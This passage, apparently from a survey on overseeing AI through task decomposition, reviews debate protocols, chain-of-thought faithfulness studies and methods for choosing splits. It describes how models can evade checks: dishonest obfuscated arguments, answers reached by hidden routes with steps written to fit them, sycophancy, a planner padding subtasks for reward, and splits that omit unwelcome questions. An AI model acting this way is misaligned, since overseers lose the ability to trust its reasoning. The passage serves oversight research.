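The direction is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. For example, suppose he gives a claim a 70% probability and she says this is too high. If his estimates for the subclaims imply 40%, she gains 0.3 times the weight. If they imply 80%, she loses 0.1 times the weight. The weights grow each round. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger the more Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

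Now suppose Alice uses the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048. Bob doesn't know where the factor is, so he says that exactly one of the two ranges contains it, with a probability of 50% for each. This is consistent with his view that the number isn't prime. After 20 rounds, he says that the remaining claim is false with probability ε = 1/1,048,576. If Alice says that he is too doubtful, she gains ε when the claim is true and loses 1 − ε when it is false. On average, her reward before weighting is

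```
(1 − ε) × ε  −  ε × (1 − ε)  =  0
```

Saying that Bob is too confident also gains her nothing on average, because she could gain only if she knew more than he does about where the factor is.

If Alice is honest and Bob wrongly doubts her, she can keep choosing the subclaim on which he is most wrong. Eventually he has to give an estimate close to the truth, or the human does in the last round, and Alice is rewarded for having predicted the correction. Because later rounds carry more weight, this reward can make up for her earlier losses.

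But Bob could get away with his doubts by spreading them thinly. If Alice's argument has 100 steps that must all be right, he can say that exactly one is wrong and that each is equally suspect. His estimate for each step is then off by only 1%, although he has denied the conclusion completely. To prevent this, the proof that honesty pays requires Alice's splits to be *stable*. A split is stable with parameter ρ if the following holds for every ε, however the errors in the subclaims are related:

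```
if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,
then the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε
```

The smaller ρ is, the less the conclusion depends on any single subclaim. Suppose Alice says a drug works because most of the 99 published studies support it.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 | about 4 |
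| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 | 50 |
| A proof with 100 steps, all of them needed | 1 | 100 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in a debate with d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice who has stable splits and can answer every subclaim in them has an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. They also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to roughly 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, so her best policy is to answer correctly.

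The result has several limits. It holds on average over many questions, so the debate can still reward a wrong answer to a particular one. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so in training he has to keep adapting to her. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but building him by the proof's method would require already knowing the right answers. He also needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ when she makes q subclaims at a time. For ten subclaims, 2³ᑫ is about a billion. The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the mistake, and a version from July 2026 contains the new definition.

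If Alice has no stable split, Bob can still avoid losing to a false argument, but he can also defeat a true one. The protocol is then safe but not useful. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the protocol returning no answer, and notes that the protocol would be of little use if this happened on many important questions.

### Arguments that one error can overturn

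How often the protocol is useful depends on how many real arguments are stable. Barnes pointed out in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that stability excludes every kind of argument in which errors can add up, including mathematical proofs and any other argument that needs all its steps to be right. These are also the cases where pⁿ shrinks fastest. She added that the protocol does not solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments.

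Many safety claims have this form too, such as the claim that a program has no security holes. A decomposition is sound only if no worker breaches a constraint, so one breach among thousands of actions falsifies the claim that nobody did anything impermissible. An argument that checks the actions one by one is therefore as unstable as a long proof.

Some of these arguments can be rebuilt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. For code, Alice could provide overlapping tests so that one badly designed test doesn't undermine the whole case. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that a stable argument always exists if there is enough independent evidence, but someone has to establish that the evidence is independent. If 66 studies support a drug and 20 of them used the same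 faulty instrument, that one mistake is enough to overturn the majority.

Two other assumptions may fail. Irving explained in the discussion that Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows, for example because they are copies of the same model. A stronger Alice could steer the argument in ways Bob can't follow. The human verdicts at the end must also be reliable. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error as a major problem for debate and asks whether Bob could be allowed to block questions that exploit it. For instance, if people tend to reject unwelcome claims, Alice could get a claim rejected by phrasing it in an unwelcome way.

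*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes stability a rule of the debate. After Alice splits a claim into subclaims, she loses at once if Bob shows that too few errors would overturn her argument. Otherwise Bob chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues with that. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a drug. If she says that 50 do, Bob can reject her argument because a single error would overturn it. If she says that 66 do and the drug lacks majority support, at least 17 of those 66 subclaims must be false, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one by choosing at random.

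Bob has to be lucky in every round, but the debate can be run many times. With three rounds and ρ = 4, he catches a dishonest Alice in at least one debate out of 64 on average, so 300 debates give him about a 99% chance of catching her at least once. Checking everything would mean going through 99³ claims, almost a million. For arguments as fragile as the one with 50 studies, Bob would need about 125,000 debates to catch her once.

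This protocol covers the same class of problems as the one with the estimator, but its guarantee is stronger because it holds for each individual question, and each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that the number of human verdicts required can't be reduced much further. Even with the best available split, any protocol that uses only people's verdicts, and no knowledge of how they reach them, needs on the order of ρᵈ verdicts to find a flaw. Better debate rules therefore won't be enough for fragile arguments. Progress would require other information, such as the structure of a formal proof or regularities in how people judge.

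### Tests with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they call the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. The prover and estimator were Llama models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, and they debated answers to questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset. Larger AI models gave the final verdicts in place of a human.

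The training did not work. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% for the smallest model, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a debate that Guan and Hou reproduce, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is not merely a matter of scale, and that models won't necessarily learn to respond to incentives that are good in theory. But they tested no large models, so their experiment can't rule out scale as the full explanation. Their debates were also shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The result shows that the method is hard to train, but the experiment didn't test whether a well-trained estimator could cope with obfuscation.

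A simpler kind of debate has done better. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) tested a setup in which one model proposed a solution, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. On difficult logic puzzles, the judge was about 11 percentage points more accurate with the critic than when it heard only the proposer's explanations, for models from both Anthropic and Google. The gains were smaller in mathematics and programming, and there was no clear gain with the weakest models. Further exchanges between the proposer and the critic added little.

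The judges seem to have relied heavily on the critic. For one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Part of the difference may be because the questions the critic got wrong were harder. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges often just approved what the critic said, and note that judge and critic always came from the same family of models, so they may share blind spots. Nobody split the solution into subclaims in these debates, so a dishonest split could not arise.

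In the 2025 discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving said that experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. He wanted new datasets built for that purpose and more debates between people. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who study each case closely. She also wanted a stricter test of whether debate reaches the right answer with very high reliability, not only whether it does better than some alternative by a statistically significant margin.

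## Whether the answer really comes from the subtasks

Voting and debate both assume that the answer depends on the claims an overseer examines. But a language model can reach its answer in some other way and write steps to fit it. An overseer who checks those steps learns little about why the model gave that answer.

### Faithful reasoning and correct reasoning

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Measuring faithfulness in chain-of-thought reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) quotes this definition from Jacovi and Goldberg. Reasoning can be faithful or correct without being both.

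Suppose the hospital lets an AI decide which patients to transfer to the partner hospital. For one patient, the AI writes:

```
The patient is fit to travel.
The partner hospital can do the operation.
Therefore the transfer can go ahead.
```

Both facts are true and the conclusion follows, so a doctor who checks the three lines finds nothing wrong. But the AI used neither fact. It approves everyone who has waited more than a year. This patient isn't harmed, because the two facts justify the transfer, but the rule endangers the next patient who has waited that long and isn't fit to travel. If the AI had judged fitness by age alone and written that down, its reasoning would have been faithful but wrong, and the doctor could have corrected it.

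Overseers sometimes don't need faithfulness. A computer-checked proof establishes its theorem even if the AI guessed the theorem first and found the proof later. The same is true of any argument whose steps are enough to establish the answer, as long as somebody verifies all of them. But overseers often check only a sample of the steps, or judge from past work how far to trust the next answer. In those cases, they need the written steps to be the ones that produced the answer.

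### Three ways to write out the steps

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting a question makes a model's reasoning more faithful. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets to a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and compared three methods:

- **Chain of thought:** the model reasons step by step in ordinary prose and then answers.
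- **Splitting in one context:** the model writes subquestions and answers them one by one, with the original question in view.
- **Splitting with fresh contexts:** the model writes subquestions, and separate copies answer them without seeing the original question. The model uses their answers to fill in or revise the remaining subquestions. It then answers the original question from the full list.

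One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With fresh contexts, one copy of the model gives the year The Shins formed (1996) and another gives the year Paramore formed (2004), and neither copy's context mentions the comparison.

Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues used indirect tests. In the *truncation* test, they cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer. A model that reaches its usual answer after the first step probably didn't need the others. In the *corruption* test, they inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue, and checked whether the final answer changed. In the *hint* test, the user remarked that a particular wrong answer was probably right. The researchers never saw the model mention this remark in its reasoning, so any loss of accuracy must come from an influence that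 the written steps left out.

| | No written reasoning | Chain of thought | Splitting in one context | Splitting with fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score (higher means the model needed more of its reasoning) | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy after a wrong hint, in percentage points | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

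Answering each subquestion in a fresh context gave the best results on all three tests of faithfulness. Most of the improvement on the corruption test came from writing subquestions at all, whereas the improvements on the other two came from answering them separately. Splitting the task within one context made the model more easily swayed by the hint than it was with ordinary reasoning or no reasoning, so subquestions give little protection if the model answering them can see which answer the user wants.

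A second hint produced no clear difference. When the right answer in every worked example was "A", accuracy fell by 1.2 points with chain of thought and by 2.8 with splitting in one context. It rose by 2.1 with fresh contexts, which the researchers attributed to noise. The evidence that isolation protects against hidden influences therefore comes mainly from one kind of hint.

Using fresh contexts was less accurate than chain of thought. It gained only 2.1 points over answering without written reasoning, compared with 6.3 for chain of thought. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, using fresh contexts scored 85.7%, lower than the 88.0% for answering without written reasoning.

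Even with fresh contexts, the answer often didn't follow from the steps. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the inserted mistakes should almost certainly have changed the answer, but only a third of answers changed. The model therefore responded to at most about half of the mistakes that mattered, and with chain of thought to at most one in seven. Some of the unchanged answers may still have followed from the steps, because the model wrote the rest of the reasoning itself and could have corrected the mistake.

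The corruption test also undervalues arguments with redundancy, such as the one based on 66 of 99 drug studies. A mistake about one study should not change that conclusion, even if the model took every study into account, so a tester would have to reverse at least 17 of them at once to change it.

### What a fresh context leaves out

A worker who doesn't see the original question doesn't see any hint in it either, and can't easily slant a subanswer towards a preferred conclusion. However, the model that writes the subquestions and the model that combines the answers still see everything. Either could let the hint influence the final answer, which probably explains why accuracy still fell by 9.2 points.

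Isolation works only if each subquestion makes sense by itself. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) calls a subquestion *self-contained* when it names everything it asks about, or describes it well enough to need no other lookup, and doesn't depend on another subquestion's answer. "When did Paramore form?" is self-contained because it names the band, unlike "When did they form?" Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context. When it got no answer, it might ask the same thing again.

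A subquestion can also remain answerable and lose its connection to the task. *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the example of a question about the executive producer of a film with music by Jerry Goldsmith. The model should have found Goldsmith's films first and then looked up the producer. After the model shortened the split, the second subquestion no longer depended on the first, and the answer came out as Steven Spielberg instead of Ronald Shusett, who worked on *Alien*. (Spielberg was in fact an executive producer of *Gremlins*, which Goldsmith also scored, so the answer is defensible. But it didn't come from the list of films.)

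Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a subtler drawback when they tested for flattery. Simulated users introduced themselves with an opinion on philosophy, politics or language technology, then asked a related question. A model that ignored the user's opinion should disagree with it about half the time. The model disagreed in 4.7% of cases with chain of thought, and in 14.7% when it answered subquestions in fresh contexts. The researchers concluded that the rate was higher with fresh contexts probably because the subquestions failed to convey who was asking. The model also discussed the user's views openly in its reasoning, so the flattery wasn't clearly a failure of faithfulness.

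The context that lets a model skip the steps is also what workers need to understand the principal's intent. Workers who lose it at a handoff can do good work on the wrong task. For example, a worker who cannot learn the user's politics may also be unable to learn that the user is twelve years old or allergic to penicillin.

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they "blind" the people who assess patients in a drug trial, telling them what to measure and why but not which patients received the drug. In the hospital, the doctor who judges fitness to travel needs to know that the journey takes three hours, but not that the director wants a shorter list. Sometimes useful evidence can't be separated from a suggested answer, as in "I think she can travel, since she visited her daughter last week."

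When it is unclear what context to leave out, the coordinator can ask the same subquestion twice, once with the full context and once without it. If the answers agree, the context probably made little difference. If they disagree, the worker with more context may have learned something important or followed a hint, and a person has to find out which. This roughly doubles the work of answering the subquestions.

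### Models that no longer need the steps

A model that can't solve a problem without written steps has to use them. As models improve, they can solve more problems without written steps, so this reassurance covers fewer problems. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) reported that larger and more capable models reasoned less faithfully on most of the tasks studied.

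*Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three models trained to reason at length before answering were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though that comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found such models generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

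How much a model relies on its steps seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on its answer. They trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts the final answer from the network's internal activity, and compared it with a second AI model that could read only the text written so far. On exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved gradually.

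Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between the rates at which the two improved as the reasoning went on. A gap near 0 means both improved at about the same rate.

| Model | Recall questions | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the gap was substantial even on the harder questions. Model size also mattered. On the recall questions, the probe could decode the answer early in the largest DeepSeek model's reasoning, but in the smallest model its accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

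An early prediction doesn't prove that the remaining steps contributed nothing, since a model may be checking a correct hunch, as a person might. But when the researchers stopped the models as soon as the probe was confident, they cut the text by up to 80% on recall questions and 30% on science questions, with similar accuracy. Much of the text was therefore unnecessary for the answer. Backtracking and sudden realisations were exceptions, occurring almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot.

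AI systems in general are also becoming harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests of models. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

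OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the ability to reason without written steps partly to *pretraining*, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without written steps, and some changes to a network's design improve this ability too. If this is right, the ability comes with general improvement, and developers can't easily avoid it by changing only the later stages of training. OpenAI calls the ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor. A model that can reason without written steps may still use them.

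### Testing whether a model uses an imposed split

Many models no longer need a prepared split for tasks that once seemed to require one. If an overseer imposes a split anyway, the final answer can look the same whether the coordinating model combines the subanswers as instructed or solves the whole task itself without relying on them.

A stricter version of the corruption test could tell these apart. The tester replaces one subanswer with a false one that would lead to a different final answer. Let y′ be that different answer. The model's reliance on the subanswer is then

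```
P(final answer is y′, with the false subanswer)
  −  P(final answer is y′, with the original subanswer)
```

The second term removes cases in which the model would have given y′ anyway. The false subanswer should concern something the model can't know from memory. The model may sensibly disbelieve a claim that Paramore formed in 1980, but it can't use its memory to reject a subanswer that the partner hospital's only surgeon is away until May. It may still object openly, for example because another document gives a different date, and then the overseer learns about the conflict. It is worrying if the model approves the transfer without mentioning the surgeon. The tests should use copies of real tasks so that no false answer reaches a patient.

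The tester would run this on two groups of tasks: those the model can solve when it must answer immediately, and those it can't. If the model's answers really come from the subtasks, reliance should be high in both groups. If reliance is 90% on the tasks the model can't solve alone and 20% on those it can, then the answers in the second group mostly don't come from the subtasks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found some evidence of this. Their model's answers were least sensitive to truncated or corrupted reasoning on OpenBookQA, the dataset on which it did best without any reasoning. But that is one dataset and one model from 2023, and the datasets differ in other ways too.

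A developer could try to train models to rely on their steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that rewarding a model for its written reasoning might make its reasoning safer and hard tasks easier to supervise, but might also make the text a less faithful record of how the model decides. For instance, if the reward depends on whether the reasoning looks careful, the model could learn to produce that appearance without reasoning carefully. Rewarding high reliance in the test above would be more direct, but the model could also learn to accept false subanswers it should question.

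When the rule for combining the subanswers is simple, a program can apply it, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, so the final answer necessarily depends on the subanswers. But the model that writes the subquestions may already have an answer in mind and ask only what supports it. When deciding on a patient's transfer, it might ask whether the patient is fit to travel and whether the partner can operate, but not whether the patient has agreed to go. Every subanswer is then true, and the program uses all of them. To detect this, the tester can have several copies of the model split the same task, after telling half of them that the transfer is probably right and the other half that it is probably wrong. If the two halves consistently ask different subquestions, the expected answer is shaping the split.

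## How to choose a decomposition

When several copies of a model each split the same task, the overseer has to pick one of the splits. The best choice depends on what the split is for. Researchers have proposed ways to find the split that uses the fewest resources, is most likely to produce a right answer, is easiest for people to check, or gives a result that accords with human values.

### The cheapest split

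People split everyday tasks without being taught how. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that they do it to save thinking. Suppose someone has to get from work to the post office, a journey they rarely make. If they often stop at a café that is roughly on the way, and the route from there is easy to plan, they may prefer to go to the café first rather than work out the quickest route. This takes much less planning, though the walk may be a little longer.

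In this account, a *subgoal* is a place to reach on the way, and a set of subgoals has a value that depends on both walking and planning:

```
value of one leg            =  − (steps taken)  − (time spent planning the leg)
value of one journey        =  sum over its legs, using the best available subgoals
value of a set of subgoals  =  average value over all the journeys that may come up
```

The best set has the highest average. Since the average covers every journey, a good subgoal is one that helps with many of them.

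Splitting a route at a halfway point can reduce the search needed to plan it. Suppose a planner on a grid of streets examines every crossing in order of distance until it finds the goal. If the goal is ten blocks away, it may have to examine 221 crossings. With a known crossing halfway, it can do two five-block searches instead, examining at most 122 crossings in all (61 each). Someone who wanders at random gets no such benefit. They might reach the goal without passing the halfway crossing, so having to visit it first makes the journey longer. Correa and colleagues found the same contrast when they ran different search methods on a small grid. The most efficient split therefore depends on how the worker plans, and a split that suits people may not suit an AI.

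The researchers tested the account on 806 people, using 30 networks of eight points each. Participants first made several journeys through a network. The points were placed at random on a circle, so distances on the screen gave no information about the connections, and participants could see only the connections of their current point. The researchers then asked them which point they would visit along the way, which they would set as a subgoal, and which they would choose for instant teleportation. The answers fitted the account better than two rival theories of what makes a good split. They fitted even better with a rule of thumb, choosing the point that lies on the largest number of shortest routes. That rule and one version of the account usually pick the same points, so people may use the rule as a shortcut.

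The account explains how people save effort, but it leaves out two things that matter to an overseer. The formula doesn't include the time it takes to check the work, though one could add it as a third penalty. It also leaves out any constraint unless someone has added a penalty for breaking it. Without that penalty, the shortest route to the post office scores best even if it crosses a private garden.

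### The most accurate split

The main drawback of splitting a task for a language model is the extra text the model has to read and write. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of answering a question, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The scores are averages over tests of mathematics, programming, writing and reading.

| Method | Average score |
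|---|---|
| Answer at once | 48.6 |
| Reason step by step in one answer | 65.7 |
| Make a plan and carry it out in one answer | 64.7 |
| Take a step, look at the result, choose the next step | 67.3 |
| List the subtasks, then do them in order in separate calls | 67.8 |
| List the subtasks with their dependencies, so that some can run in parallel | 69.4 |

No method was best at everything. Orderly reasoning suited mathematics, and looking at each result suited programming. Parallel subtasks worked best for writing and for questions that need several sources, but they used about four times as much text as methods that stay within one answer.

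Liu and colleagues therefore had the model choose a method for each question. A second model call then rates confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the system tries another method, up to three times. On programming and on questions with several sources, the system came close to the accuracy of the best single method while using about a quarter of the average amount of text. In about 85% of cases it settled on a method that stays within one answer, which agrees with Anthropic's advice to try a single agent before adding subagents.

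The confidence check seems to have helped at least as much as the choice of method. On the programming test, the full system scored 88.6%, compared with 86.6% when it always began by answering at once and 86.0% when it chose a method but skipped the check. These differences amount to three or four problems out of 164.

Liu and colleagues also found that a larger model helped more when it did the subtasks than when it wrote them. They advise using a strong model as the worker and one with only basic skills as the splitter. Their evidence comes from mathematics problems, which contain everything the solver needs to know. Their advice is poor for tasks such as the conversation with the malicious gardening tutor, where the splitter wrote no question about deception.

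Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, worked out when splitting improves accuracy at all. In their method, a model either declares a problem simple enough to solve or splits it, and then treats each part in the same way. A part can refer to the result of another part, in which case it has to wait. The model then merges the results level by level. If nobody corrects mistakes along the way, splitting can beat a direct attempt only if

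```
P(the split is right) × P(the merge is right)  >  P(a direct attempt is right)
```

A split task succeeds only if the split, the merge and every part succeed, so it can't be more reliable than the split and merge alone. Suppose a model solves a problem directly 80% of the time, and each of four parts 95% of the time. All four parts then succeed about 81% of the time, so the split and merge together have to succeed more than 98% of the time to improve on the direct approach.

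In the experiments, Llama 3 70B had to take a given letter from each word in a list and join the letters. When the worked examples in its instructions came only from other kinds of task, splitting began to help once lists reached between 10 and 20 words. With worked examples of the same task, it began to help between 20 and 50 words. Splitting was also faster, taking 5.8 hours for 100 lists of 90 words, compared with 21.3 hours for a method that reasoned through each list several times and chose the most consistent answer.

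The researchers recorded where the errors arose. These are the results without examples of the same task:

| Words in the list | Splits right | Merges right | Simple parts right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99% | 93% | 85% |
| 50 | 100% | 93% | 92% | 42% |
| 90 | 100% | 81% | 90% | 11% |

The splits never failed, because cutting a list into shorter lists is easy. The merges got worse as the lists grew, and even the best available method was nearly always wrong on the longest lists.

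The merging instructions allowed the model to repair mistakes in the parts. When a part was obviously wrong, for example because the splitter had left out the list of words, the model sometimes ignored it and solved the whole problem itself. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues note that the merge then becomes another attempt at the whole problem and no longer depends on the parts being right. This is fine if only accuracy matters, but an overseer who has checked the parts has then checked work that the answer doesn't depend on. Someone who wants both accuracy and effective oversight could allow repairs and have the model report each one, so that the overseer knows which results it replaced.

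### The split that is easiest to check

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, start from the checking. Under their rule of *contract-first decomposition*, a coordinator may hand over a task only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely. If the result would be too subjective, too costly or too complex to verify, the coordinator splits the task further:

```
delegate(task):
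    if there is a reliable and affordable way to verify the result:
        give the task to a worker, together with the agreed check
    otherwise:
        split the task, and apply the same rule to each part
```

The coordinator keeps splitting the task until every part matches an available check, such as automated tests or a formal proof. It therefore has to decide before the work begins how a worker will show that its part is finished. *DelegateEval* (2026), a benchmark for personal AI agents, also takes this point from the proposal. Because verification adds overhead, Tomašev and colleagues exempt short, unimportant tasks whose outcome is fairly certain. They want stricter safeguards for irreversible actions, so sending an email needs more supervision than drafting one.

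The rule assumes that further splitting eventually produces parts that somebody can verify. One example from Tomašev and colleagues is the request to "design a compelling logo". A coordinator could split it into checks that the logo uses the company's colours, is readable at small sizes and doesn't resemble a competitor's, but a logo could pass all three and still be dull. Tomašev and colleagues accept that such tasks need a person to say what he or she values and give repeated feedback, so some parts have to go to people. Bowkis and colleagues expect that research subtasks will also still need judgement after the split. A coordinator that is only allowed to hand out verifiable parts has a reason to drop whatever it can't verify, which may be what the principal cared about most.

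Aksu proposes a more cautious rule in the design for an AI system called Maestro Order. The system splits a task only if the parts are independent or have a clear order, and only if it can verify each part. Otherwise it solves the task whole and checks the result. If neither the whole nor the parts are verifiable, Tomašev and colleagues' coordinator keeps splitting, whereas Aksu's system leaves the task whole. Aksu reasons that every extra part can fail, so splitting without checks adds failures that nobody can catch.

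Maestro Order also checks how the parts are recombined. Each part declares the kinds of input it needs and output it produces, and a program compares these declarations before any model starts work. The program can detect, for example, that one part will produce a list of names when the next needs a single date. Another check covers the combined result.

How much a check helps depends on how well it tells right results from wrong ones. In Aksu's model,

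```
odds of being right after passing  =  odds before  ×  P(pass if right) / P(pass if wrong)
```

Suppose a worker is right 55% of the time, and the check passes 90% of right results and 15% of wrong ones. The ratio of these pass rates is 6, so a result that passes is right 88% of the time. A result that also passes a second check of the same quality is right about 98% of the time, provided the two checks don't miss the same errors. If workers learn what the check overlooks, the ratio falls towards 1, and a result that passes is little more likely to be right than an unchecked one. Aksu therefore prefers checks that run the work, such as tests of a program, to checks that judge whether it looks right.

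Neither rule measures how much a split helps the person checking the work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*. People had to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for difficult programming contests. Before they started, an AI reorganised each program into smaller pieces and described what each piece was meant to do. The researchers required the reorganised program to give the same outputs as the original on the tests, so it kept the original's mistakes.

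They scored a split by how fast people made progress with it:

```
assistive value  =  ∫₀ᵀ  (share of tests passed after t minutes of repair)  dt
```

The value of a split is the area under the curve of progress over time. Suppose people have an hour to repair the program, and it passes no tests until someone fully repairs it. The split scores 50 if the repair takes 10 minutes, but only 10 if it takes 50 minutes.

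Wen and colleagues had people repair programs that AI models had split in different ways, and asked what helped or hindered them. They then showed GPT-4 just five pairs of better and worse splits with these comments. GPT-4 learned from the examples how to criticise a split, improve it, and choose the best of several. They tested this with 30 programmers on 30 new problems. The whole study took 177 hours of human work.

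| | Programs fully repaired without a split | With the learned split | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% | 3.3 times as fast |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% | 2.4 times as fast |

With the split, non-experts did about as well as experts without it. They took 12 minutes instead of 40 to get programs to pass 68% of the tests. The learned split also helped more than a mechanical rule that put every loop and condition into its own piece. It hardly helped with problems that people could already repair quickly.

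A good split can expose a mistake. In one program, a piece called `toggle_doors` called another, `toggle_single_door`, for each door in turn, which made it obvious that the program treated the doors as independent when in the problem they affected one another. In another program, separate pieces for two special cases led people to notice that a third was missing. Naming the purpose of each piece made the omission easier to see, whereas the splits in the deception experiments hid the questions nobody had asked.

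When people compared two splits without doing the repairs, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing the five examples. An overseer who chooses the split that looks clearer is therefore probably guessing. It is better to try both on a few tasks with known mistakes and time the repairs.

The experiment also shows that the best split for checking work may be a bad one for doing it. When Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write programs in separate pieces from the start, it passed 37.4% of the tests on one benchmark, compared with 41.5% when it wrote them as usual. This is another reason to split the solution only after the AI has solved the task.

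All the programs in the human study were faulty, so it doesn't measure how well people distinguish faulty programs from good ones. The researchers also didn't test subtle errors that people tend to overlook, such as deliberately hidden security flaws.

### Training a planner to split well

Wen and colleagues' splitter learned what helps people find mistakes. Mai and colleagues want to train one whose solutions accord with human values. Their plan uses three AI systems. The *planner* is more capable than people and learns to split tasks. The *judge* is about as capable as a person, and people have already trained it to share their values. The *verifier* is a program with fixed rules for deciding whether an answer is correct. In simplified form, training works like this:

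```
repeat:
     update the judge with people's current views, on tasks that people can assess
     for each hard task:
1        the planner splits the task into subtasks
2        for each subtask:
3            the judge solves it
4            the judge rates the solution
5        the planner combines the solutions
6        the verifier checks whether the combined result is correct
7        reward  =  verifier's score  +  sum of the judge's ratings
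8        the planner learns from the reward
```

The update at the top lets people keep retraining the judge as their values change. Recursive reward modelling, by contrast, leaves people out once the AI systems become more capable than they are.

In line 1, the planner splits the task. Amplification leaves this to a person, but Mai and colleagues doubt that people can split enough difficult tasks. Lines 2 and 3 penalize the planner for writing subtasks that a human-level model can't manage, because the judge then solves them poorly and the reward falls. In line 4, the judge rates its own solution, so a mistake in its values could affect both the solution and the rating. Line 5 gives the planner sole control over recomposition. Line 6 covers only what fixed rules can decide, such as whether a program gives the right output.

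Line 7 adds up the ratings, so using more subtasks can increase the reward. Suppose the verifier gives 1 for a correct result and the judge gives 1 for each good part. A correct solution in three parts then scores 4, while a wrong solution in ten trivial parts scores 10. Averaging the ratings instead would remove this incentive.

Rewarding subtasks doesn't always lead to padding. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) describes a system in which one model invents practice tasks for another and earns rewards for the subtasks it declares. The researchers worried that the model would insert irrelevant steps, but its action sequences stayed about the same length, and a larger share of the steps contributed to the final task. This offers only mild reassurance, because the system uses a different reward and isn't about human values.

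The whole plan depends on part-to-complete generalization, the hypothesis that acceptable parts combine into an acceptable whole. Mai and colleagues hope that the planner will learn the purpose of the judge's ratings and apply the same standards when it combines the parts. They base this hope on an analogy with experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's feedback. They also argue that loopholes would be hard for a planner to exploit, because the judge has to approve every part.

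The paper, which appeared at a 2025 workshop, reports no experiment, and there seems to be no published test of the hypothesis since. In the slides for a talk, *Towards Scalable Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Mai still lists building a benchmark for it and implementing the method as next steps. Developers do train models to split tasks for other purposes. In *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026), a small model that splits web tasks first learns to imitate subtasks written by a teacher model. A model trained this way can also learn to leave out whatever its teacher leaves out.

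### Moving the problem where nobody looks

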